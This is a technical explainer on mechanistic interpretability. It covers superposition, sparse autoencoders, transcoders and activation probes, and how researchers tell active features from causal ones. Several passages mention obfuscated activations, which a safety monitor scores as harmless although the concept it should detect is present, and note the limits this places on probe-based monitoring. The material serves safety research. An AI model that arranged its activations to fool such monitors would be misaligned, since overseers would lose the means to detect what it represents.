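# Finding the active and causal features inside a language model, and the limits set by obfuscated activations

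## Activations, features and the difference between active and causal

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. For a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude, researchers record the numbers that the model computes on the way to an answer, then try to work out what they represent and which of them the answer depended on. Safety researchers are particularly interested in this because a model's outputs often don't show how it arrived at them. For example, a model may refuse a request because it has detected a danger or because the request contains a word that usually precedes a refusal, and the two refusals can read the same.

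An internal feature can be active when the model answers but not cause the answer. Listing the active features is fairly easy, but getting evidence about which of them caused the answer takes experiments.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Almost all current models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) for each token, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention module moves information between token positions, so a name at the start of a sentence can affect the prediction at the end. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately.

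An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. The residual stream is the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer l as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ + MLPₗ

where hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, and the other two terms are what the attention module and the MLP of that layer add to it. Applied from the first layer upwards, the formula makes the residual stream at any depth equal to the token's starting vector plus the sum of everything the layers have written so far. (It leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, which complicates the sum only slightly.) Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ask how much each component contributed to it.

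After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer inside an MLP. In some image models, a fair number of neurons each represent one thing, but this seems to be rare in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 account of deep learning theory, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Such a neuron is called polysemantic.

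Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence in Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model that Anthropic released in March 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they searched for interpretable directions in the model's residual stream. For 82% of the directions they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer correlated above 0.3 with the direction's activity. They also examined random samples of 50 neurons and 50 directions, and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts and were much harder to interpret than the directions.

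The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than its activations have dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this by training a small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave one dimension to each of the two most important features and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning that each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

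Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if only one feature is present, at strength 1, a reading along either neighbouring direction gives cos 72°, or about 0.31, when it should be 0. This error is called interference. Readings along the other two directions give about −0.81, which the ReLU sets to 0. Interference does little harm as long as the features seldom occur together, and most properties of text (a mention of the Louvre, a missing bracket) are absent from most sentences.

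A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a model can store still grows exponentially even if the model must be able to read each one back with a linear operation.

It is less certain how far this describes real language models. Elhage and colleagues themselves considered it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis. They point out that polysemantic neurons can arise in networks with enough neurons for every feature, and that the methods for extracting interpretable features can succeed without superposition.

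### A feature as a direction

If neurons are the wrong unit, researchers need another one. The usual choice is the feature, a property that the model represents internally, modelled as a direction in activation space. The claim that models represent properties in this way is the linear representation hypothesis. In symbols, an activation h is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

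where φ₁ is the direction for the first feature and α₁ is how strongly that feature is present. The projection of h onto φ₁ (their dot product, for a direction of length 1) gives an estimate of α₁, blurred by interference from the others. Adding a multiple of φ₁ to h should make the model behave as if there were more of that property in the text.

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis says that models represent all their features as directions, and the weak version says that they represent some features this way. The strong version has clear counterexamples. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including the days of the week, which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle, and the numbers in two-digit addition, which three other models arrange in a spiral. A day's position on a circle is an angle, which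 no single direction captures. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers, but says that directions approximate many features well enough to be useful.

The weak version has the opposite defect, since almost nothing could refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that any claim of linear representation should name the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. An experiment on a small model trained on the board game Othello shows why the definition of the feature matters. Neel Nanda and co-workers tried to read the state of each square from the activations with a linear classifier. Its accuracy was between 62% and 75% when they labelled stones as black or white, but reached 99% when they labelled them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The activations contained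 the board state in both cases, but represented it as a direction only under the second description. Researchers may therefore fail to find a feature because they have defined it differently from how the model represents it.

For the rest of the work, the idea that a feature is a direction is a working hypothesis. It holds well enough for many properties to be worth using, but each case needs checking.

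### Three claims about a feature

When a researcher reports that a feature "is involved" in a behaviour, this can mean at least three things.

**A feature is active on an input** when the model's activation, projected onto the feature's direction, exceeds some threshold. This can be checked in a single run of the model, but whether the feature's label is accurate is a separate question. Templeton and colleagues tested the label of a direction that seemed to represent the Golden Gate Bridge by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade texts on which the feature fired. Strong activations matched the label closely. Weak ones matched it less closely and also occurred on texts about other San Francisco landmarks. It was harder to measure whether a feature fires every time its concept is present, partly because it is difficult to generate an unbiased sample of texts about a concept.

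**The feature predicts the behaviour across inputs.** Umbrellas in the morning predict a muddy football pitch in the afternoon, but establishing this takes a record of many days, including dry ones. For a model, the evidence is a labelled set of inputs, some with the behaviour and some without, and a test on examples not used to choose the feature. A feature that is active during every refusal and every ordinary answer does not predict refusal. In Lee and colleagues' formal version, a property is linearly represented if some linear readout of the activation recovers it with an average error below a stated tolerance.

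To show that a feature causes a behaviour, researchers need to change the feature inside the running model, leave the rest alone, and see whether the behaviour changes as the claim implies. Seeing the two occur together is not enough, just as umbrellas appear when a pitch gets wet but banning them would not keep it dry. Unplugging a lamp, by contrast, puts the light out, and plugging it back in restores it, which is evidence that the power supply causes the light.

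Templeton and colleagues tested these questions separately in their study of a "code error" feature. The feature fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on typos in English prose. This supported the label, but they stated that it did not yet show any effect on the output. They then changed the feature's value directly. Forcing it high on correct code made the model produce an error message, and forcing it strongly negative on faulty code made the model predict the output the program would have given without the bug.

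Forcing a feature far outside its usual range shows that its direction can drive a behaviour, but not that it did so at its ordinary strength on a particular prompt. The natural way to test that is to remove or reduce the feature on that prompt.

A causal feature also need not predict the behavior it causes. Every house fire needs oxygen, but oxygen does not predict which houses will burn, because it is present in all of them. Similarly, a feature that is active throughout every conversation could be necessary for refusal, and a search for features that correlate with refusal would miss it.

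Researchers define "feature" differently. Barez and colleagues define a feature as causally relevant, so a direction with no effect would not qualify. The looser definition, under which a feature is any represented property, is more convenient when the property's effect is in dispute.

### Turning a behaviour into a number

To show that a feature caused a behaviour, we need a metric for how much of the behaviour is present before and after the intervention. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses possible metrics using a standard test sentence: "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". A competent model continues with "Mary".

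One metric is the log-probability of the answer, log P(Mary). Another is the logit difference between two answers, logit(Mary) − logit(John). A token's log-probability is its logit minus a normalising term that depends on all the logits. This term is the same for Mary and John, so the logit difference equals the difference between their log-probabilities.

Whether a component counts as a cause depends on the metric, because the logit difference cancels any effect that is the same for both names. Suppose a component raises the logits of all names equally because a name fits the grammar. It is a cause when measured by log P(Mary), which it raises, but irrelevant when measured by the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", which it leaves unchanged. Both results are right, because log P(Mary) measures what led the model to say "Mary" at all, and the logit difference measures what led it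 to say "Mary" rather than "John".

A component can also favour an answer by lowering the logits of other answers. Suppose a component subtracts 1 from the logit of any name that has already occurred twice. It adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of Mary, but a researcher who measured only Mary's logit would see no effect. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) deals with this problem in multiple-choice questions by measuring the change in the correct answer's logit relative to the average change over all four options.

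Probabilities can also distort a component's measured effect, because they depend exponentially on the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is an even cruder metric. If ten components contribute equally to an answer, only the one that carries it over the threshold appears to matter. They prefer the logit difference, though it can produce false positives. An intervention that merely damages the model tends to flatten its predictions, which looks like an improvement if the model had favoured the wrong answer. They advise computing several metrics and checking the individual logits.

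Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much the choice of metric and method matters. They used the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had identified the attention heads involved (a head is one of the parallel units of an attention module). Two of these heads work against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda altered each sentence by swapping one name, restored the original output of one head at a time, and counted a head as found if its effect differed from the average by two standard deviations. They found both opposing heads when they used the logit difference as the metric, but only one when they used probability. A plausible reason is that the correct answer's probability in the altered sentence is already low and has little room to fall. None of the combinations of metric and method they tried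 found all the known heads.

The behaviour also depends on a comparison. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes the usual practice of defining a behaviour as the change in a metric between two inputs, such as one that calls for a singular verb and one that calls for a plural. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in" to illustrate how the choice of comparison affects which components are found. Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" identifies the components that handle the landmark, while comparing it with the same phrase in Italian identifies those that handle the language.

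Many behaviours of interest to safety researchers, such as flattery or deception, are not expressed in a single token. Researchers often measure them by having a judge, either a person or a second model, grade the whole response against a written rubric. This grade is closer to what people care about, but it depends on the rubric's wording and the judge's own mistakes. A coarse grading scale also has the same threshold problem as accuracy, so a feature with a real but modest effect may leave every grade unchanged.

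*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) measures refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) inside the model, using the strength of the activation along a chosen trait direction as the metric. This gives a smooth number for a diffuse behaviour. But it explains only the level of an internal feature, and linking that feature to the actual response requires separate evidence.

### The order of work

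*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) sorts the field's methods into those that observe activations, disentangle them, intervene on them, or trace circuits. Researchers investigating a single behaviour use most of these in sequence. They first decompose the activations into candidate features, commonly with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They list the candidates that are active on the input, test which of them change the chosen metric when altered, and trace how the causal ones connect across layers. They then check how much of the behaviour the account covers and whether it holds up under another metric or on other inputs. This procedure is hardest to apply to obfuscated activations, which a monitor (a detector that runs on activations)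 scores as harmless even though the concept it should detect is present.

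## Listing active features with a learned dictionary

If an activation h is a weighted sum of feature directions, listing the active features means finding the directions and their weights. Researchers can record h but don't know the directions or the weights. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates both from a large sample of activations, on the assumption that only a few features are active on any one token.

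### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has one hidden layer, much wider than the activation it reads. Each unit of that layer is a latent, a candidate for a feature. The encoder computes the latents' strengths, z, from the activation:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

Each row of the matrix W_enc is a direction. The dot product of h with that direction, plus a bias, gives the latent's raw value, and the function σ then sets most of these values to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the latents that remain:

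ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The decoder columns d₁, d₂ and so on make up the dictionary. Apart from the constant b_dec, ĥ is the weighted sum we started with, so researchers usually take a latent's decoder column as its feature direction. The difference h − ĥ is the reconstruction error.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction error. But an SAE with more latents than dimensions could copy h by using a great many latents at once, which would make the list unreadable. To prevent this, designers add a sparsity rule, usually one of three.

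The L1 rule uses ReLU as σ and adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

Here λ sets the weight of the activity penalty relative to accuracy. Scaling down every latent and lengthening its decoder direction to match would lower the penalty without changing ĥ. Templeton and colleagues prevented this by multiplying each latent's strength in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. The penalty also lowers the strength of correct latents, a defect called shrinkage. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured shrinkage in a toy model by holding fixed which latents were active and refitting their strengths. The strengths rose by 22.5% in the L1 SAE and hardly changed in an SAE trained with the TopK rule.

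TopK keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. A variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit across a whole batch, which lets some tokens use more latents than others. Latents that are never selected get no training signal and may stay permanently inactive, so designers often add a loss term to reactivate them.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold θ:

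JumpReLU(v) = v if v ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

Values above the threshold pass through at full strength. The penalty is on the number of active latents instead of their sum.

Templeton and colleagues trained L1 SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

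### The same activation can have two lists

Suppose a dictionary contains three directions of length 1: (1,0), (0,1) and (0.707,0.707). The model produces the activation (2,2). One description uses two latents at strength 2:

2 × (1,0) + 2 × (0,1) = (2,2)

Another uses only the diagonal latent, at strength 2.83:

2.83 × (0.707,0.707) = (2,2)

Both reconstruct the activation exactly (up to rounding), so the choice between them depends on the sparsity rule. The L1 penalty is proportional to 4 for the pair and to 2.83 for the diagonal, so training with it favours the diagonal. A penalty on the number of active latents also favours the diagonal, and TopK with k = 1 allows only the diagonal.

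If (1,0) stands for "French" and (0,1) for "law", the list for this activation would show a single latent for French law, and the "French" latent would be inactive. Without the diagonal direction in the dictionary, the same activation would make both "French" and "law" active. If the dictionary contained only (1,0), the best reconstruction would be (2,0), with an error of (0,2), and law would not appear on the list. The model's activation is the same in all three cases, so what counts as active depends on the dictionary as well as on the model.

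### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes an activation at one place in the model but doesn't describe the computation that produced it. A transcoder is trained to predict the output of an MLP from its input, through a sparse layer of latents:

z = σ(W_in h_in + b_in), h_out ≈ W_out z + b_out

Each transcoder latent connects something in the MLP's input to something in its output. Barez and colleagues advise that SAEs are often enough for the residual stream, but that researchers need transcoders to analyse what an MLP layer does.

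A cross-layer transcoder extends this to many layers. Its latents read the residual stream at one layer and help to reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training them, credits researchers at Anthropic with introducing the method in 2025. In symbols, the output of the MLP at layer m is approximately

W(1→m) z₁ + W(2→m) z₂ + … + W(m→m) zₘ

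where zₗ holds the latents that read layer l. The attraction is economy. With a separate dictionary for each layer, a feature that persists through ten layers may appear as ten latents, while a cross-layer transcoder can represent it once.

It's less clear that transcoders describe a model better. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that published comparisons disagree. In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, transcoders matched or beat SAEs, but in six layers of Gemma 2 2B they did strictly worse than SAEs trained on the MLP's output. In an image generator, *DifFRACT* (2026) found transcoders comparable to SAEs or modestly better in all six settings tested. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier had very similar accuracy whether per-layer or cross-layer transcoders replaced its MLPs. The cross-layer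 kind was preferable there because it shows how much each layer contributes to each later one.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) asked whether transcoders are needed. They treated the positive and negative activity of each MLP neuron as two separate latents, kept only the strongest latents on each token, and compared the result with 13 published transcoders. With a small trained correction, the neurons reproduced the model's predictions more closely than the transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP's output less well. Many transcoder latents were also near-copies of single neurons. In the late layers of the Gemma models, these near-copies accounted for more than half of all latent activity.

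The neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder latents, though their weaker ones were not. This qualifies the usual view that neurons are too polysemantic to interpret. Transcoders were still clearly better on narrow concepts such as particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder latent fired most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron did so in almost none. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that the more a cross-layer latent relied on its connections to later layers, the less it resembled any real neuron. They call this evidence preliminary, but it is a reason to check cross-layer connections against the original model.

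An SAE on the residual stream is the natural choice for listing the features present at one point in the model. A per-layer transcoder is suited to finding what a particular MLP computed, and a cross-layer transcoder is suited to tracing a feature over many layers.

### From an activation to a labelled list

Imagine that a model refuses to answer "How do I kill a Python process?", and a researcher wants to know which features were active.

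The researcher has to choose a layer and a token position. Information only moves forward through the text in these models, so the activation at "kill" cannot reflect the words "Python process" that follow. Similarly, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) note in *Steering LLMs?* that "bar" has the same activation in "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". A list of active features taken at "kill" shows what the model represented when it reached that word. To see what the model had available when it began to answer, the researcher can take the list at the end of the prompt.

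The next step is to set a threshold, because an activation barely above zero may mean little. Templeton and colleagues observed that rounding weak activations down to zero can make latents more specific without adding much reconstruction error. A simple method is to run the SAE on a calibration set of ordinary prompts and count a latent as active only when it exceeds, say, 99% of its values there. With labelled texts, researchers can fit the threshold to the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen measured the share of tokens in each text on which a latent fired, tried cut-offs from 5% to 95%, and kept the one that best separated texts with and without a given label. The best cut-off could differ between latents.

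The list will still contain many latents for things like questions, English and programming. Dropping the latents that are also active on a similar prompt that the model answers, such as "How do I stop a Python process?", removes most of these. It also removes any shared latents that the refusal depends on.

The remaining latents need labels. The usual method is to collect the texts on which a latent fires most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. Multiplying the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits also helps, because it shows which tokens' logits the latent would directly raise or lower. This calculation ignores what later layers do with the direction, so it is more informative near the end of the model. If a latent's top texts are all threats of violence and it raises the logit of the token "sorry", the label should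 include both facts.

Finally, researchers test the label on new texts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a common procedure in which they gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the texts that most strongly activated a latent and asked for a short description. Another copy of the model then used only the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate the latent. Fifty of them did and the other 50 were random texts that did not, so guessing would score 50%. The random texts make this a fairly easy test. The label "programming", for example, might score well for a latent that responds only to commands that end a process. Near misses, such as texts about starting a process, would make the test harder.

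### Missing, split and absorbed concepts

The list of active features can omit a concept because the dictionary has no latent for it. Cirillo and colleagues warn that an SAE is not guaranteed to contain the concept a researcher is looking for. Bal used hand-written examples to look for 83 concepts in a published SAE for GPT-2 small, and found a closely matching direction for only 7. One of those 7 latents never fired when its concept was present. A few latents were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. The exact rate is weak evidence because it comes from one researcher's audit of one layer in a small model.

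Korznikov and colleagues tested the same problem with artificial data. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 present at a time, and trained four types of SAE with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them, including JumpReLU and BatchTopK, recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. A rare feature adds little to the average error, so giving it a latent reduces that error only slightly. This is a problem for safety work, where the behaviour of interest may be rare.

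Other concepts are in the dictionary but spread over several latents. In feature splitting, one latent in a small SAE becomes two or more in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied latents for the first letter of a word in the Gemma Scope SAEs, an open collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Some letters had a single good latent, but detecting the letter L worked much better with two latents than with one.

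Absorption is harder to notice. A latent appears to represent a general concept but doesn't fire on some clear examples, because more specific latents represent the concept there instead. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words beginning with L and another for the word "lion". An accurate list of the features active on "lion" would include both. But adding the L direction to the "lion" latent gives the same reconstruction with one fewer active latent, just as the diagonal replaced the pair in the example above. The L latent then fires on "lamp" and "ladder" but not on "lion", and its top examples don't reveal the gap. *A is for Absorption* found higher rates of absorption in wider and sparser SAEs, so a bigger dictionary can make the problem worse. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't see splitting or absorption in their transcoders under ordinary training, though some of their modified training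 methods could induce them.

### Different training runs give different dictionaries

The latents an SAE learns depend on the random weights it starts from. If the latents were the model's own features, the starting weights shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The runs shared only 30% of their latents.

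Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined which latents come back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and counted a latent as recurring in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. They also compared sparsity rules, with these results for SAEs that had about 60 active latents per token:

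| Sparsity rule | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The L1 rule gave the most repeatable dictionary but the worst reconstruction. More training made TopK latents more stable, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable latents tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable latents. The unstable latents also occupied a similar region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that SAEs often find the same region but divide it into directions differently each time. If so, claims about the region may be more reliable than claims about individual latents in it.

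Transcoders also learn different latents when the training seed changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their seed. In nearly all settings, most of the latents that recurred were copies of neurons. Even with a million latents, only about 22,000 recurred. Anyone basing a finding on a single latent should therefore retrain the dictionary, or at least check a second one, before treating that latent as part of the model.

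### Reconstruction error and random baselines

If an SAE explains 65% of the variance, the other 35% is in the reconstruction error, which no listed latent accounts for. This error may be noise or may contain the feature that matters. Researchers who edit a latent usually add the original error back, as Jørgensen and Hansen did, so that any change in the output comes from the edit and not from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction.

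However, a small reconstruction error doesn't prove that the dictionary is right. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's work, neurons reconstructed the MLP's output worse than transcoders did but preserved the model's predictions better, so some of the variance that transcoders capture has little effect on the model's behaviour.

Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE would score if it had barely learned its directions. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and versions with part of the SAE fixed at random values. The best version required each decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. It scored 0.87 on the label test, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The gap was also small for detecting concepts from single latents (0.69 against 0.72), and the restricted version scored slightly higher on a test of editing facts (0.73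 against 0.72).

These results are less damning than they first appear, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 still lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees, which leaves room for learning, and the encoder was trained as usual. With decoder directions completely fixed, the variance explained by a JumpReLU SAE fell from 85% to 58%, and the fact-editing score of a BatchTopK SAE fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6. But in one setting, completely random directions detected concepts as well as trained ones (0.70 for both). With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

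SAE latents can also get high label scores when the underlying model has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and some latents still scored high. The stability test did reveal the problem, because few of those latents recurred across seeds. In image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that one published metric rated an untrained SAE above trained ones. A high label score is therefore worth reporting only alongside a random baseline's score on the same test.

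### Are SAEs still useful?

Two large evaluations in 2025 lowered expectations for SAEs. *AxBench* (2025) compared methods for detecting a named concept and for steering a model towards it, and simple methods beat SAEs at both. For steering, prompting the model to include the concept worked better than raising the corresponding latent. Kantamneni and co-workers tried 113 classification tasks and found that classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than those trained on the original activations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

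Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that these evaluations test SAEs on the wrong task, because the researcher names a concept in advance. An SAE's reconstruction contains no more information than the original activation, so SAEs have no natural advantage on such tasks, and developers have specifically trained chat models to follow prompts. They argue that SAEs are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, such as when finding what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents while it adds two numbers.

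I find this reply persuasive as far as it goes.

An incomplete or unstable dictionary can still supply good hypotheses about which concepts the model contains, because other methods can check them. But a concept may be present even if no latent for it fired.

Jørgensen and Hansen dispute the steering result itself. They suspected that the latents had poor labels, so they matched latents to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and chose a steering strength for each latent separately. On the *AxBench* scoring system, SAE steering then came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but still fell short of prompting. Their method keeps only the best matches between latents and tags, so it shows that some latents steer their concepts well, but not that a researcher can expect to find such a latent for any given concept.

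Some critics of SAEs don't reject them. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how the field evaluates SAEs, and propose their random baselines as a minimum test for new designs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. That seems right on present evidence. SAEs are good for generating candidate features when nobody knows what to look for, but a classifier trained directly on the activations is usually a better place to start when researchers can name a concept and collect examples of it.

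## Reading activations with probes and in words

A probe is a classifier trained on activations to detect a chosen concept. For example, to find out whether a model represents a request as dangerous, a researcher might label some prompts as dangerous and others as harmless, run the model on all of them, and record the activation at one layer and one token position. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the labels from these activations, without changing the model.

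### Four kinds of probe

The simplest is the mean-difference probe. Its direction is the average activation on the dangerous prompts minus the average on the harmless ones:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

The score of a new activation h is the dot product w · h, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or no.

A logistic probe also uses a single direction, but finds it by training:

P(dangerous) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

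Training adjusts w and b until the correct labels get high probabilities. Unlike the mean difference, this can discount directions in which activations vary for irrelevant reasons. But it can also fit noise, because in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can almost always separate 2,000 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Designers therefore penalise large weights and judge the probe only on examples left out of training.

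An MLP probe adds a hidden layer:

score = w₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

An MLP probe can detect properties that no single direction captures, such as a day's position on a circle. It may also compute things that the model doesn't. If one direction represents "the question is in French" and another represents "the answer is in French", the probe can learn to detect that the two languages differ, even if the model never compares them.

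An attention probe reads every token and learns which ones to rely on:

score = a₁(v · h₁) + a₂(v · h₂) + … + b, where the weights a are a softmax of q · h₁, q · h₂, …

Here the probe learns how much weight to give each token, using q, and what to detect in it, using v. If only 5 tokens in a 1,000-token prompt contain evidence of danger, a plain average gives those five just 1/200 of the total weight. An attention probe can give them most of it.

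As with an SAE, the researcher has to choose a layer and a token position. Researchers usually train probes at many layers and keep the one that does best on a validation set. They should then report its result on a third set of examples, because the best of 40 layers will look good partly by luck. The end of the prompt is a safer position than the answer's tokens, where a probe might detect a refusal just because the model has already written "sorry".

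### Recall at 1% false positives

A probe gives a score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which it flags a conversation. A monitor that runs on millions of conversations needs a low false-alarm rate. Researchers therefore often report recall at 1% false positives, which is the share of true cases the probe catches when the threshold is set to flag at most 1% of harmless ones.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 harmless prompts and 200 dangerous ones. The researcher lowers the threshold until 100 harmless prompts score above it. If 150 dangerous prompts also score above it, recall is 150/200, or 75%. Accuracy would be a poor measure here because a probe that flagged nothing would be right on 98% of the prompts.

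Good recall can still leave reviewers with mostly false alarms. If one conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, a million conversations include 1,000 dangerous ones, and this probe flags 750 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, or 1%, so only about 7% of the flagged conversations are dangerous. The metric also requires a large set of harmless prompts, because with only 100, one odd example determines the threshold.

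### When a probe learns a surface cue

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, which may not be the intended concept. Suppose activations have two dimensions, one for danger and one for informal writing, and all the dangerous prompts in the training data are informal. If the dangerous prompts average (2,3) and the harmless ones (0,0), the mean-difference direction is (2,3). The probe scores a prompt by its dot product with this direction, so an informal but harmless prompt at (0,3) scores 9, while a formal but dangerous prompt at (2,0) scores only 4. The probe ranks the harmless prompt as more dangerous, though it may have separated the training examples perfectly.

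Matching the harmless prompts to the dangerous ones reduces this problem. If the researcher makes the harmless prompts informal too, their average becomes (0,3), the direction becomes (2,0), and the same two prompts score 0 and 4. In practice, the harmless prompts should share the topic, length, format and alarming words of the dangerous ones. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" is a good match for a question about killing a person.

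Matching removes only the cues the researcher thought of, but a test on a held-out domain can expose others. For example, the researcher might train the probe on requests about weapons and fraud, then test it on requests about poisons. A random split of one dataset is a weaker test, because both halves share the same accidental cues.

A control task tests whether the probe could have succeeded by memorising. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it from the word's activation. Because the labels are random, the probe can do well only by memorising words. If an MLP probe scores 95% on the real task and 92% on the control, memorising could explain most of its success. Scores of 91% and 60% from a linear probe would be better evidence that the activations represent the concept.

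A probe that passes these tests on ordinary inputs may still miss a concept in an obfuscated activation, or detect something that the model doesn't use. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) measured how large the second problem can be. They built mean-difference probes for concepts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to infer but never stated. Each probe averaged activations from prompts that implied the same concept through different cues and asked different questions about it, which should cancel out most surface cues.

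They then used a method called the Jacobian lens to split each probe's direction into two parts. One part explained only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it for the matching part of another concept's probe changed the answer to fit that concept on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder did so on 28%. Most of what a probe reads may therefore have little effect on the answer.

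### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, needs no labelled examples. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. Each entry here gives the change in one coordinate of the final residual stream when one coordinate of the activation at layer l changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these slopes over 1,000 prompts, over positions t in each prompt, and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

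J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

The slopes for a single prompt partly reflect how the model uses a concept in that particular prompt. Averaging the slopes across contexts keeps the effects that recur, but it cancels out any effect that raises a word's score in some contexts and lowers it equally in others.

To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_l and convert the result into token probabilities as the model would after its last layer:

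readout = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

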